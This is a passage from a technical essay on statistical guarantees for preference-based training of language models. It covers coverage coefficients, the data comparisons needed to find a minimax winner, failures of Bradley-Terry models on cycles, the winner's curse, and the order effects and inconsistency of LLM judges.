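The coefficient grows roughly as n/2, and the bound guarantees nothing once n reaches 20. The largest density ratio of best-of-n is n on each side, so C∞ is n². At n = 16, C∞ is 256, and even an ε₁ of 0.002 would be too large to guarantee anything.

Trained policies usually move much farther from the reference policy than best-of-16 does. A common measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, a policy with a KL divergence of k has a factor of at least eᵏ. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8, according to Mroueh's formula. In the summarisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, the trained policies reached KL divergences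 between 27 and 64. A divergence of 29 implies a factor of at least about 4 × 10¹² for one side alone. Ye and colleagues conclude from similar figures that the coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings. They found an average divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, treating one as the source of the other's training data.

A policy can be good even when its guarantee is empty. In Gao and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter experiment, their method moved the policy by 29, yet its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 28% to 70%. This shows that errors needn't be arranged in the worst possible way, although it doesn't test minimax winners, because that policy maximised a learned score.

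C₂ also ignores generalisation. If every candidate model compares answers using a few shared features, a model that is wrong about a rare answer will also be wrong about common answers with the same features, and the error will show up in the data. The coefficient of Ye and colleagues accounts for this. For each model in the class, it divides the square of the model's average difference from P̂ on the policies' pairs by the mean squared difference on the data, and takes the largest ratio. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is never larger than C₂ for the same policies. But nobody knows how to calculate it for a large neural network.

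### From training loss to ε₂

A developer observes the training loss rather than ε₂. For a model fitted by cross-entropy, the relevant quantity is the excess log loss, which is the model's average loss on comparisons from μ minus the average loss P* would have on them. It equals the average KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions.

Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh also uses, says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). For a label with two possible values, this distance is simply |P̂ − P*|. Squaring and averaging over μ gives

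ε₂ ≤ √(excess log loss / 2).

An excess of 0.02 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, therefore gives ε₂ ≤ 0.1. This bound is nearly exact for the fifteen-judge cycle. The true probabilities there are all 0.6 or 0.4, so P* has a log loss of 0.673. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 0.5 for every pair and has a loss of 0.693, so the excess is 0.020 and ε₂ is 0.1. A model that misses the cycle entirely therefore has a loss only 3% higher than a perfect model's. Least squares doesn't need the inequality, because the excess squared loss in the predicted probability equals ε₂².

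The loss of P* is unknown, so held-out loss alone does not determine the model's error. A held-out loss of 0.68 could come from a nearly perfect model of judges who are almost evenly split, or from a poor model of judges who mostly agree. Suppose instead that each pair has two independent labels, y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 if the judge prefers a and 0 otherwise. The product (P̂ − y₁)(P̂ − y₂) then has expected value (P̂ − P*)², because the noise in the two labels is independent. The average of this product over held-out pairs from μ estimates ε₂² without requiring P*.

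The estimate is noisy, though. When judges are nearly evenly split, each product is close to plus or minus 0.25, so 10,000 double-labelled pairs give a standard error of about 0.0025, which is as large as ε₂² when ε₂ is 0.05.

### From sample size to ε₂

Ye and colleagues choose P̂ by maximum likelihood from a finite class 𝒫 of antisymmetric models and assume that the class contains P*. With m comparisons, their analysis implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error on the pairs in the data is at most

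log(|𝒫|/δ) / m.

The same rate holds for new pairs from μ, up to a constant factor not included in the figures below. For a million candidate models and 95% confidence, log(|𝒫|/δ) is 16.8, and about 6,700 comparisons bring ε₂ down to 0.05. A uniform guarantee required 12 million labels for a single prompt with a hundred responses. The number needed here is far smaller because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models and doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

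The dependence on coverage offsets much of the reduction in comparisons. Keeping the shortfall to at most 0.05 requires a number of comparisons proportional to C₂. In the best-of-n example, that is about 35,000 comparisons at n = 4 and 460,000 at n = 16.

These figures also depend on a small class of models. Ye and colleagues note that the result extends to infinite classes if a limited number of models can approximate all the others. Counting models directly doesn't help with neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula requires more than four trillion comparisons to reach ε₂ = 0.05, while the summarisation dataset used by Gao and colleagues has about 93,000 training comparisons. Large networks often generalise better than such counts suggest, but the evidence for a small ε₂ then has to come from held-out data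 rather than the formula.

The assumption that the class contains P* matters just as much. With a class of Bradley-Terry models, ε₂ can't fall below 0.1 in the fifteen-judge cycle, however many labels there are, when the data contain the three pairs equally often. A general preference model avoids this limit. It also avoids a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, which appears in the bounds of Huang and colleagues. The factor arises because large differences between high scores barely change the win probability, which makes scores harder to estimate than probabilities.

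### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers often report a preference model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which it predicts the labelled winner. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is above or below one half. In the following cycle, the learned model's prediction is on the correct side of one half for every pair.

| Pair | True probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
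| a beats b | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| b beats c | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| c beats a | 0.99 | 0.51 |

If the three pairs are equally common, the learned model and P* have exactly the same expected accuracy, 67%. But the learned winner plays a with probability 49/51, and b and c with probability 1/51 each. Its true win rate against c is 2.9%.

A model can also have high accuracy and still be wrong about the rare response z, since the model in that example orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Low accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate error either. If judges split 51 to 49 on every pair, a perfect model has an accuracy of 51%. Ye and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry models reach about 70% in practice and take this as a sign that the model is too simple, but disagreement among judges could produce the same figure.

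In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study a setting where only the order of responses matters. They assume that a true score decides every comparison, so there are no cycles and no margins to estimate. They measure a learned score's error by how often it disagrees with the true score about the order of two responses from π_ref. This error can be zero while the squared error in the scores is arbitrarily large, because multiplying all scores by ten leaves the order unchanged. They prove that if the ordering error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate. But the ordering error is still an average over pairs from π_ref, and the true win rate can fall if n is too large.

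### Failures on rare prompts

All these errors, like the win rate, are averages over prompts as well as responses, so a model can fail completely on a rare kind of prompt and still have a small average error.

Suppose 1% of prompts ask about drug doses. On those prompts, the model ranks the worst answer first, though judges always prefer any other answer to it. The model is exact on the other 99%, so its average error ε₁ is at most 0.01. The learned winner wins half the time on ordinary prompts and never on dosage prompts, for an average win rate of 49.5%. That is only 0.005 below one half, but a user who asks only about doses gets the worst answer every time.

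If dosage questions later rise to 20% of prompts, the guaranteed win rate drops to 40%, even though the policies haven't changed. The density ratio has to include the change in prompts as a further factor, which is 20 for dosage questions.

The coverage coefficient can also be misleading in the opposite direction. With independent draws from π_ref, C₂ is the average over prompts of C(π̂, x) · C(π′, x), following the per-prompt coefficients in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Suppose both factors are 1 on 99% of prompts and 1,000 on the rest. The average factor for each policy is only about 11, but C₂ is about 10,000, and with ε₂ = 0.05 the bound is too large to rule anything out. If every policy is available, however, the learned winner is predicted to win at least half the time on each prompt, so we can bound the two groups of prompts separately. The difficult 1% can add at most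 0.005 to the shortfall and the other prompts at most 0.05, for a total of at most 0.055.

That calculation gives a guarantee for the average, but not for the difficult prompts. A guarantee for a particular topic requires a bound on the error within that topic. If the topic makes up a share s of the prompts, an overall error of ε₂ allows an error of up to ε₂/√s within it. For a topic with a 1% share and ε₂ = 0.05, this is 0.5, so the learned winner could lose every comparison on that topic. Keeping the error within the topic to 0.05 would require an overall ε₂ of 0.005, which takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, unless the developer collects extra labels on that topic.

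## Which comparisons must the data contain?

A guarantee against every rival generally requires data that compare the true minimax winner with every rival. It isn't enough for the winner's responses to be common in the data. If the preference relation has a known structure, such as one score per response, far fewer comparisons can be enough. But if the assumed structure is wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

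### What two comparisons imply about a third

Suppose judges prefer a to b 70% of the time and b to c 70% of the time, and nobody has compared a with c. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. The odds of a against b and of b against c are both 7 to 3, so the odds of a against c are 49 to 9, which is a probability of 0.84. Under a general preference relation, the probability that judges prefer a to c can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the other two probabilities are.

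The missing value determines the minimax winner. If a beats c at least half the time, a policy that always plays a is a minimax winner. If c always beats a, the three responses form a cycle, and the winner plays a, b and c with probabilities 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. A developer who doesn't know which case holds can guarantee a true win rate of at most 38.9%, by playing a with probability 4/9 and b with probability 5/9. More labels on the first two pairs can't raise this guarantee, because the calculation already treats those probabilities as known exactly.

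With K responses, the Bradley-Terry model needs only K − 1 comparisons, as long as they link all the responses together, while a general preference relation needs all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 responses, that is 99 comparisons versus 4,950.

These counts assume exact probabilities. With a finite number of labels, errors build up along a chain. If each link is a 70% preference estimated from 1,000 labels, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.07 for one link but 0.69 between the two ends of a 99-link chain. Comparing every response with the same common response avoids most of this buildup, because any two responses are then at most two links apart.

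### Three kinds of coverage

A developer who only wants the minimax winner doesn't need the whole relation. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, ask how much of a game the data must contain for a learner to find its equilibrium. Their games can last many rounds, and the choice between two responses is the one-round case. They distinguish three conditions:

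- Single-policy coverage: the data contain the winner's own responses, including the pairs that arise when the winner plays against itself.
- Unilateral coverage: the data contain the pairs that arise when the winner plays against any other policy.
- All-policy coverage: the data contain every pair.

With ten responses, the conditions require the following numbers of distinct pairs, not counting comparisons of a response with itself, which are ties by definition.

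| Condition | Winner always plays one response | Winner mixes three responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Unilateral coverage | 9 | 24 |
| All-policy coverage | 45 | 45 |

When the winner is a single response, single-policy coverage provides no information about how it compares with any other response. Unilateral coverage provides exactly the comparisons that the minimax guarantee concerns, which are those between the winner and every other response. If the data never compare the winner with a response b, then b might beat it every time. A comparison between two losing responses does not help determine whether the winner beats either of them.

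Errors on the remaining pairs can still mislead a developer who simply solves the fitted game. Suppose a ties with b and c, and the data cover both of those pairs. Judges always prefer c to b, but the data don't contain that pair, and the model predicts the reverse. Under the model, b ties with a and beats c, so the solver may return b, even though b actually loses every comparison with c. Cui and Du's proof that unilateral coverage is sufficient applies to an algorithm that treats uncertain pairs cautiously.

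If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from π_ref, unilateral and all-policy coverage differ only in degree. The winner's rivals include every response, so π_ref must be able to produce them all, and then it can also produce every pair. Huang and colleagues measure unilateral coverage by the largest value of

π(a|x) π*(b|x) / (π_ref(a|x) π_ref(b|x))

over all policies π, prompts x and responses a and b, where π* is the minimax winner. Suppose π* always plays a response that π_ref produces half the time, and the rarest response has probability 0.001. The unilateral coefficient is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000, while the corresponding coefficient for all pairs of policies is a million. If the winner's response is itself the rarest one, both are a million.

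Rare responses are seldom compared with each other in such data. In 100,000 comparisons on one prompt, a response with probability 0.001 appears about 200 times. Two such responses have only an 18% chance of appearing together in any of those comparisons.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

Huang and colleagues show that single-policy coverage is enough for a suitable algorithm under the Bradley-Terry model. In Theorem 7.1, they prove that it isn't enough for general preferences. The proof uses one prompt, four responses (a, b, c and d) and two possible preference relations. In both relations, a, b and c tie with one another. The relations differ only in how a, b and c fare against d.

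| Win probability against d | First relation | Second relation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 0 |

In the first relation, a never does worse than a tie, so always playing a is a minimax winner. In the second, the same is true of b. The reference policy produces a and b half the time each, so the largest ratio of the winner's probability to π_ref's is 2 in both cases. It never produces d. (It doesn't produce c either, but the two relations agree on how c compares with a and b.)

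The learner knows that one of these two relations is correct, but the labels have the same distribution under both. By the theorem, every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 under at least one of the two relations, however large the sample. This corresponds to an expected shortfall of at least 1/32, or a true win rate of at most 46.9% against the strongest rival.

The example is actually worse than the theorem states. In the first relation, the shortfall of a policy π is half the larger of π(b) − π(c) and π(d). In the second, it is half of π(a) + π(c). The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the two shortfalls add up to at least

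½ [½(π(b) − π(c) + π(d)) + π(a) + π(c)] = (1 + π(a))/4 ≥ 1/4.

The data have the same distribution under both relations, so the algorithm's output does too. Its expected shortfall is therefore at least 1/8 under one of them, which is four times the value in the theorem. Huang and colleagues get a smaller constant because they use a general inequality for pairs of models that are hard to tell apart. A policy that plays b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each has a shortfall of exactly 1/8 under both relations, so this pair cannot give a larger bound.

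The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because a response that ties with the best one must have the same score, and therefore does equally well against every other response. Without scores, a response that ties with the winner can still lose to other responses. In the first relation, for example, b ties with a, which is a minimax winner, but b loses every comparison with d.

### How much harm one missing pair can do

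Cui and Du had already proved a similar result for zero-sum games in general, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their example has two moves for each player, and the table shows the first player's payoff.

| First player's move | Second player moves left | Second player moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Down | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data contain every combination except down and left. The equilibrium is up and left if the missing payoff is 0, and down and right if it is 1. The data don't show which case holds, so no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25, whatever the sample size. Since only one combination is missing, Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is sufficient for all zero-sum games.

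This game can't represent preferences between responses, because antisymmetry requires a payoff of 0.50 whenever a response is compared with itself. Antisymmetry would also determine the missing cell, which would be one minus the payoff for up and right. Huang and colleagues show that single-policy coverage is insufficient even with this extra information. Their four-response example forces the same gap of 0.25, measured in probabilities as in this table.

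However, Huang and colleagues show only that single-policy coverage is too weak, not that preference games need full unilateral coverage. The example of a, b and c at the start of this section comes closer to Cui and Du's result, because it satisfies antisymmetry and its data lack only one pair. The best guarantee there was a win rate of 38.9%, a shortfall of 1/9.

### When weaker coverage is enough

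These lower bounds describe the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) shows that some games need less coverage. For each pair of policies, its method calculates a range of payoffs consistent with the data. In a preference game, the error then depends mainly on the rival whose range of win rates against the minimax winner has the highest upper end. A rival with a lower upper end can have a wide range without affecting the bound. If the data cover the first rival poorly, the bound can use a better-covered rival instead, with the difference between their upper ends added to the error.

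In one of their examples, the equilibrium move earns 0.75 against either of two alternatives. The data contain the equilibrium pair with probability p₁, and each comparison of the equilibrium move with an alternative with a much smaller probability p₂. A bound based on unilateral coverage requires on the order of 1/(p₂ε²) samples for accuracy ε. But about 1/p₂ samples are enough to show that the alternatives are worse, and after that only the uncertainty about the equilibrium pair matters. The requirement therefore falls to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this means 800 samples instead of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

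Preferences reduce the data needed even further, because the winner's comparison with itself is a known tie. Suppose a truly beats both b and c 75% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 labels on each of these two pairs are enough for a to lead both b and c in the data with 95% confidence. The learned winner is then a, which is also the true winner. Estimating both probabilities to within 0.05 with the same confidence would take about 880 labels per pair.

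This helps when the winner has clear leads, but it does little for near-ties and nothing for a rival that never appears in the data. A minimax winner that mixes several responses ties exactly with each of them, so more data can't rule any of them out. The range for a rival absent from the data runs from 0 to 1, which makes it the most threatening one.

Huang and colleagues give another condition, which allows some responses to be missing from the data. Their algorithm needs only some policy close to π_ref that beats the learned policy almost as often as the strongest possible rival does. This suits language models, where an exact wording may be very rare although its paraphrases are common. Suppose the response that most often beats the learned policy is a particular careful answer, and a group of equally good paraphrases has a combined probability of 0.05 under π_ref. A policy that samples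 from π_ref but keeps only this group has a coverage factor of 1/0.05 = 20, however rare each wording is.

The condition fails in the four-response example because, under the second relation, d beats a every time, while every response in the data only ties with a. A developer also can't verify the condition from the data, because it concerns how well unseen responses would do. It amounts to assuming that π_ref already produces something about as good as whatever could beat the learned policy.

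### How structure fills in unseen pairs

One way to infer the pairs missing from the data is to describe each response by a few features. Suppose the log-odds that judges prefer one response to another are

θ₁ × (difference in accuracy) + θ₂ × (difference in length).

Two comparisons are enough to determine both weights, and therefore the probability for every pair, if the ratio of the accuracy difference to the length difference is not the same in both. If the more accurate answer is always longer, by an amount proportional to its advantage in accuracy, no number of labels can separate the two weights. The model then has no basis for predicting whether judges prefer an accurate short answer to an inaccurate long one.

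With features, the data have to cover the ways responses can differ rather than the responses themselves. Like Ye and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measure coverage through the class of candidate models, so their coefficient can be finite even when the data lack some pairs.

The feature model above still gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. A slightly richer model gives each response two numbers, u and v, and sets

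ℓ(a, b) = u(a)v(b) − v(a)u(b),

where ℓ = 2P − 1 as before. This is a low-rank model, because the full table of ℓ has rank 2 however many responses there are. It is antisymmetric, and if we plot each response as a point (u, v), three points spaced evenly around a circle produce a cycle.

The formula implies a relation among any four responses:

ℓ(a, b) ℓ(c, d) = ℓ(a, c) ℓ(b, d) − ℓ(a, d) ℓ(b, c).

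If a and b don't tie, we can therefore calculate how c fares against d from how each of them fares against a and b. Comparing a with b, and every other response with both, is enough.

| Assumed structure | Comparisons needed | For 10 responses | For 100 responses | Allows cycles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | K − 1 | 9 | 99 | No |
| Two numbers per response | 2K − 3 | 17 | 197 | Yes |
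| None | K(K − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 | Yes |

### What happens when the structure is wrong

Suppose response a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90% of the time. A developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of the three pairs. As in the fifteen-judge cycle, each response wins half its comparisons overall, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

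This model predicts ties everywhere, so every policy is a minimax winner under it. The solver could return the true winner, the uniform mixture, but it could also return the policy that always plays a, which wins only 10% of its comparisons with c. More data can't help, because it only brings the fit closer to predicting ties.

Zhang and colleagues' bound includes a term for this kind of error. The bound adds the error of the best available model to the statistical error and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on coverage. The statistical error shrinks as the sample grows, but the best model's error doesn't. In the cycle, every predicted probability remains wrong by 0.4.

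Uneven data can make the model predict a false winner instead of false ties. If 45% of the comparisons are between a and b, 45% between b and c, and only 10% between a and c, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that a beats c 88% of the time, while the true figure is still 10%. Because this fit has no ties, its only minimax winner always plays a, even though a better choice exists.

If the data leave out the comparison of a with c, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, so its average error on the data distribution is zero. But it predicts that a beats c 99% of the time, when in fact a, the learned winner, loses to c 90% of the time. The learned winner also depends on which pair is missing, and would have been b if the data had left out the comparison of a with b instead.

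The smallest set of comparisons that can fit a Bradley-Terry model is therefore too small to test it. Scores can always reproduce K − 1 linked comparisons exactly, as long as no probability is 0 or 1. A test needs comparisons that close a loop, such as a against c after a against b and b against c. In the example at the start of this section, about 50 labels on that third pair would distinguish the predicted 0.84 from a probability of 0.5 or less with 95% confidence. With ten responses, nine linked pairs are enough to fit the model, which leaves 36 pairs for testing it.

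A model that allows cycles can also mispredict comparisons missing from the data. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which each wins 60% of the time, and d is a poor answer that loses to each of them 70% of the time. A developer compares a, b and c with one another but compares d only with a and b. The model with two numbers per response predicts that c beats d 10% of the time instead of 70%, because it cannot represent a response that loses to all three members of a cycle with equal win rates. One of the model's minimax winners plays a, c and d with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and its true win rate against c is only 41%.

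A neural network that takes both responses as input can represent far more relations than either of these models, so it is less likely to misfit the pairs in the data. But if a dataset contains only one comparison for each prompt, the network still has to extrapolate to every other pair of responses to that prompt, and a low error on held-out comparisons from the same source is weak evidence that it does so accurately.

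## Why do errors gather where the policy moves?

A learned preference model tends to be least accurate on the answers of the policy trained against it. Training moves the policy towards answers that are rare in the data, which gave the model few examples to learn from. It also moves the policy towards answers that the model overrates, and this selection effect occurs even when the data cover every pair equally well.

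Thin data becomes a bigger problem with more training because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a more strongly optimised policy may more often produce responses unlike the labelled ones. Munos and colleagues expect a pairwise preference model to suffer less from this than a score, because the best-fitting score for a response depends on which responses it was compared with. But they concede that with finite data, a pairwise model's accuracy still depends on how much data there is near each pair. Contrary to their expectation, a pairwise model usually generalised less well than a Bradley-Terry score in experiments reported in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), which covered helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics.

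### The selection effect

Suppose judges are evenly split between responses a and b, and a developer estimates the split from 100 labels, with a standard error of 0.05. If the developer decided in advance to play a, its estimated win rate against b would be correct on average. But the learned winner plays whichever response more labels favored, so its predicted win rate against the other response averages 54%, while its true win rate is 50%.

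The same labels are used to choose the policy and to estimate how good it is. For two policies π and π′ fixed before the labels arrive, P̂(π ≻ π′) is unlikely to be far from P*(π ≻ π′), by Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality doesn't apply to the learned winner π̂, because π̂ is a function of P̂. A valid bound has to hold for every policy that the solver might have returned. Covering a million win rates instead of one takes almost five times as many labels per win rate for the same accuracy and 95% confidence. The sample-size formula of Ye and colleagues includes the logarithm of the number of candidate models for the same reason, since the model is also chosen using the labels.

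The uniform bound still holds for the policy the solver returns, because it holds for all policies at once. The coverage bound also holds, but its coefficient must be the one for that returned policy.

According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which concerns policy learning in general, optimisation can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model, so that the chosen policy's predicted value is well above its true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is harder to notice with minimax winners because their worst predicted win rate is exactly one half, however large the errors are, whereas a policy that maximises a learned score may have a suspiciously high predicted score.

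### One good response and many rivals

Suppose a good response g truly beats each of K rivals 60% of the time, and the rivals tie with one another. The learned model is exact, except that it independently has a 5% chance of reversing each comparison of g with a rival, predicting 40% instead of 60%. The average error on these comparisons is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for any K, but the chance that g still beats all its rivals under the model is 0.95 to the power of K.

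If the learned winner moves a weight w from g to the rivals, its true win rate against g is

(1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.1w.

No other comparator does better against the policy, so the shortfall is 0.1w. In this example, a single reversed comparison moves all the weight off g. In the model, the rival that appears to beat g ties with everything else, so it is a minimax winner, and any policy that still plays g loses to it. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.95ᴷ).

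| Number of rivals, K | Average error on g's comparisons | Chance that g still beats all rivals | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.099 |

The average error over all pairs, including those between rivals, falls from 0.0018 with ten rivals to 0.0002 with a hundred, while the expected shortfall more than doubles. All pairs are equally common in the data, so this problem differs from that of the rare response z.

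A reversed comparison does less damage if the falsely favoured rival, r, has other weaknesses that the model predicts correctly. Suppose the model reverses only the comparison between r and g, and the other rivals all beat r. Its predictions then form a cycle in which r beats g, g beats the other rivals, and they beat r.

| True and predicted win rate of the other rivals against r | Weight moved away from g | Shortfall |
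|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.100 |
| 60% | 2/3 | 0.067 |
| 90% | 1/3 | 0.033 |

The assumption of independent errors matters a lot. If the hundred rivals consist of ten groups of paraphrases, and the model makes the same mistake about every member of a group, then g survives with probability 0.60 instead of 0.006. If all hundred errors occur together, it survives with probability 0.95. A language model has far more than a hundred possible answers, but g's chance of survival depends on how many independent ways the preference model can be wrong about them, which nobody knows.

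More labels make reversals less likely. If the developer estimates each 60% preference using only that pair's labels, the chance of a reversal is 40% with one label per pair and 5% with about 65. For g to beat all hundred rivals with 95% confidence, each pair needs about 260 labels.

### Which errors the learned opponent finds

A minimax winner has to withstand an opponent, but in the learned game that opponent chooses its replies with the same P̂, so it doesn't expose the model's mistakes. It exploits every weakness in the policy that the model predicts, including false ones, and misses any that the model doesn't predict.

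Suppose a and b tie, a truly beats c 90% of the time, and b beats c 60% of the time. The model is right except that it predicts a beats c only 45% of the time. The opponent can exploit this underestimate by playing c against any policy that plays a too often. To win at least half the time against c under the model, the learned winner must play b at least a third of the time. Its true win rate against c is then at most 80%, while always playing a would have won 90%. The guarantee still holds, because the learned winner truly wins at least half the time against a, b and c.

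Suppose the model also predicts that c beats b 60% of the time. Under the model, c beats both a and b, so the learned winner always plays c. The opponent never replies with a, since the model predicts that a would lose. In fact a beats c 90% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.40.

The error on a against c is the same in both cases. It was harmless while the learned winner played only a and b, but became harmful once the winner played c, because underestimating a against c also means overestimating c against a. Choosing the winner with the learned model makes harmful errors more likely, because a response the model overrates is more likely to end up in the learned winner.

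Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove results about both kinds of mistake for policies trained under the Bradley-Terry model. In one example with three responses, more than half of the data involve the best response, but a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. With probability at least 0.099, several common training methods then produce policies that score more than 0.15 below the best available policy, where true scores lie between 0 and 1. A larger sample doesn't remove the failure, because the example can be built so that the number of comparisons involving the poor response doesn't grow with the sample.

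In the other example, the starting policy is already the best available, but a good response that is rare in the data loses its comparisons by chance. Training then makes that response less likely, and the policy becomes more than 0.1 worse, again with probability at least 0.099. An underestimate can therefore do harm when the policy maximises a score. In a preference game, it harms the guarantee only if the learned winner replaces the good response with something that truly loses to it or to another response. Both examples combine the two causes, since scarce data make a large error likely and optimisation then acts on it.

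### How much people disagree

Disagreement between judges is not an error in P̂, because P* is defined as an average over judges. It does show how small the true margins are, and so how easily an error can reverse them. If each judge is drawn at random and has to pick one response, two judges agree on a pair with probability

P*² + (1 − P*)² = ½ + 2(P* − ½)².

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time. The formula gives a root-mean-square margin of about 0.17, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.67. No model of these preferences could match individual labels more than about 67% of the time. A language-model judge matched the majority vote 72% of the time, which is possible because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's choice.

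Agreement is higher on other tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two widely used collections of comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was close to 80% on 300 pairs of answers from two different language models, with ties allowed.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close comparisons, where a model is most likely to reverse the order. Reversing a close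 pair causes little loss, since the loss can't exceed the true margin times the weight moved. The large losses come from confident predictions in the wrong direction.

### Language models as judges

Many developers replace human judges with a language model that reads two answers and picks one. Such a judge is a general preference model because it doesn't need to score each answer and can produce cycles. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On the MT-Bench comparisons where human experts had a preference, the judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time.

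Order effects varied far more. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Among the sixteen judges tested for consistency, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for agreement with itself, 0.992, when the question was repeated in the same order, so repetition alone doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the judges that have it, so the results may differ when it is on.

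Longer answers can make order effects much worse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs in another.

Averaging over both orders makes such a judge antisymmetric, but not necessarily accurate. If it picks whichever answer is shown first, the average predicts a tie, which is off by 0.4 when people prefer one of the answers 90% of the time. A judge that gives the same definite verdict in both orders predicts a win rate of 100%, even if people are split 60 to 40. Norman and colleagues didn't measure how well the judges' probabilities match people's, because most providers don't disclose the necessary data. Their agreement rates therefore don't determine ε₁ or ε₂.

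Another difficulty is that training compares answers from one policy, which resemble each other more than answers from different models do. Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judges gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders.

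| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions and combine order effects with ordinary disagreement, because different people judged the two orders. The increase for the language models was not specific to Gemini's answers, since one judge's inconsistency barely changed when Feng and colleagues retested it on answers from a Qwen model. An error rate measured on answers from many models therefore probably understates the error in self-play, even before the policy moves.

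### Are the cycles real?

Cycles are the reason for using a general preference model, but some cycles in a judge's verdicts are errors. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare the answers in each triple pair by pair, averaging over both presentation orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent with any ranking for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models supplied the answers. The rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 21% to 23% of instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions to compare twenty models, they found no cycles.

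*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of only 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels. It also finds that letting a judge reason step by step before a pairwise verdict makes it more accurate but less transitive.

Much of this seems to be indecision. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had language models judge which of two texts was easier for students, and found a correlation of 0.93 across judges between order effects and violations of transitivity. The order effects occurred mostly on close pairs. The results of Feng and colleagues also suggest indecision. On the hard questions, making Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts fit a ranking with ties would require changing at least 4.08 of the 30 verdicts per question, on average. The model was inconsistent between orders on a quarter of the 15 pairs, and each of those pairs requires at least one change, which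 accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08.

These results concern language-model judges, so they don't show whether cycles in a human population are real. A population can have a cycle even if every member is consistent, as in the fifteen-judge example. But a developer who finds a cycle in P̂ can't assume that P* contains it. If P* doesn't, the learned winner may randomise between a good response and others that lose to it under P*, as in the cycle with r above.

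### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

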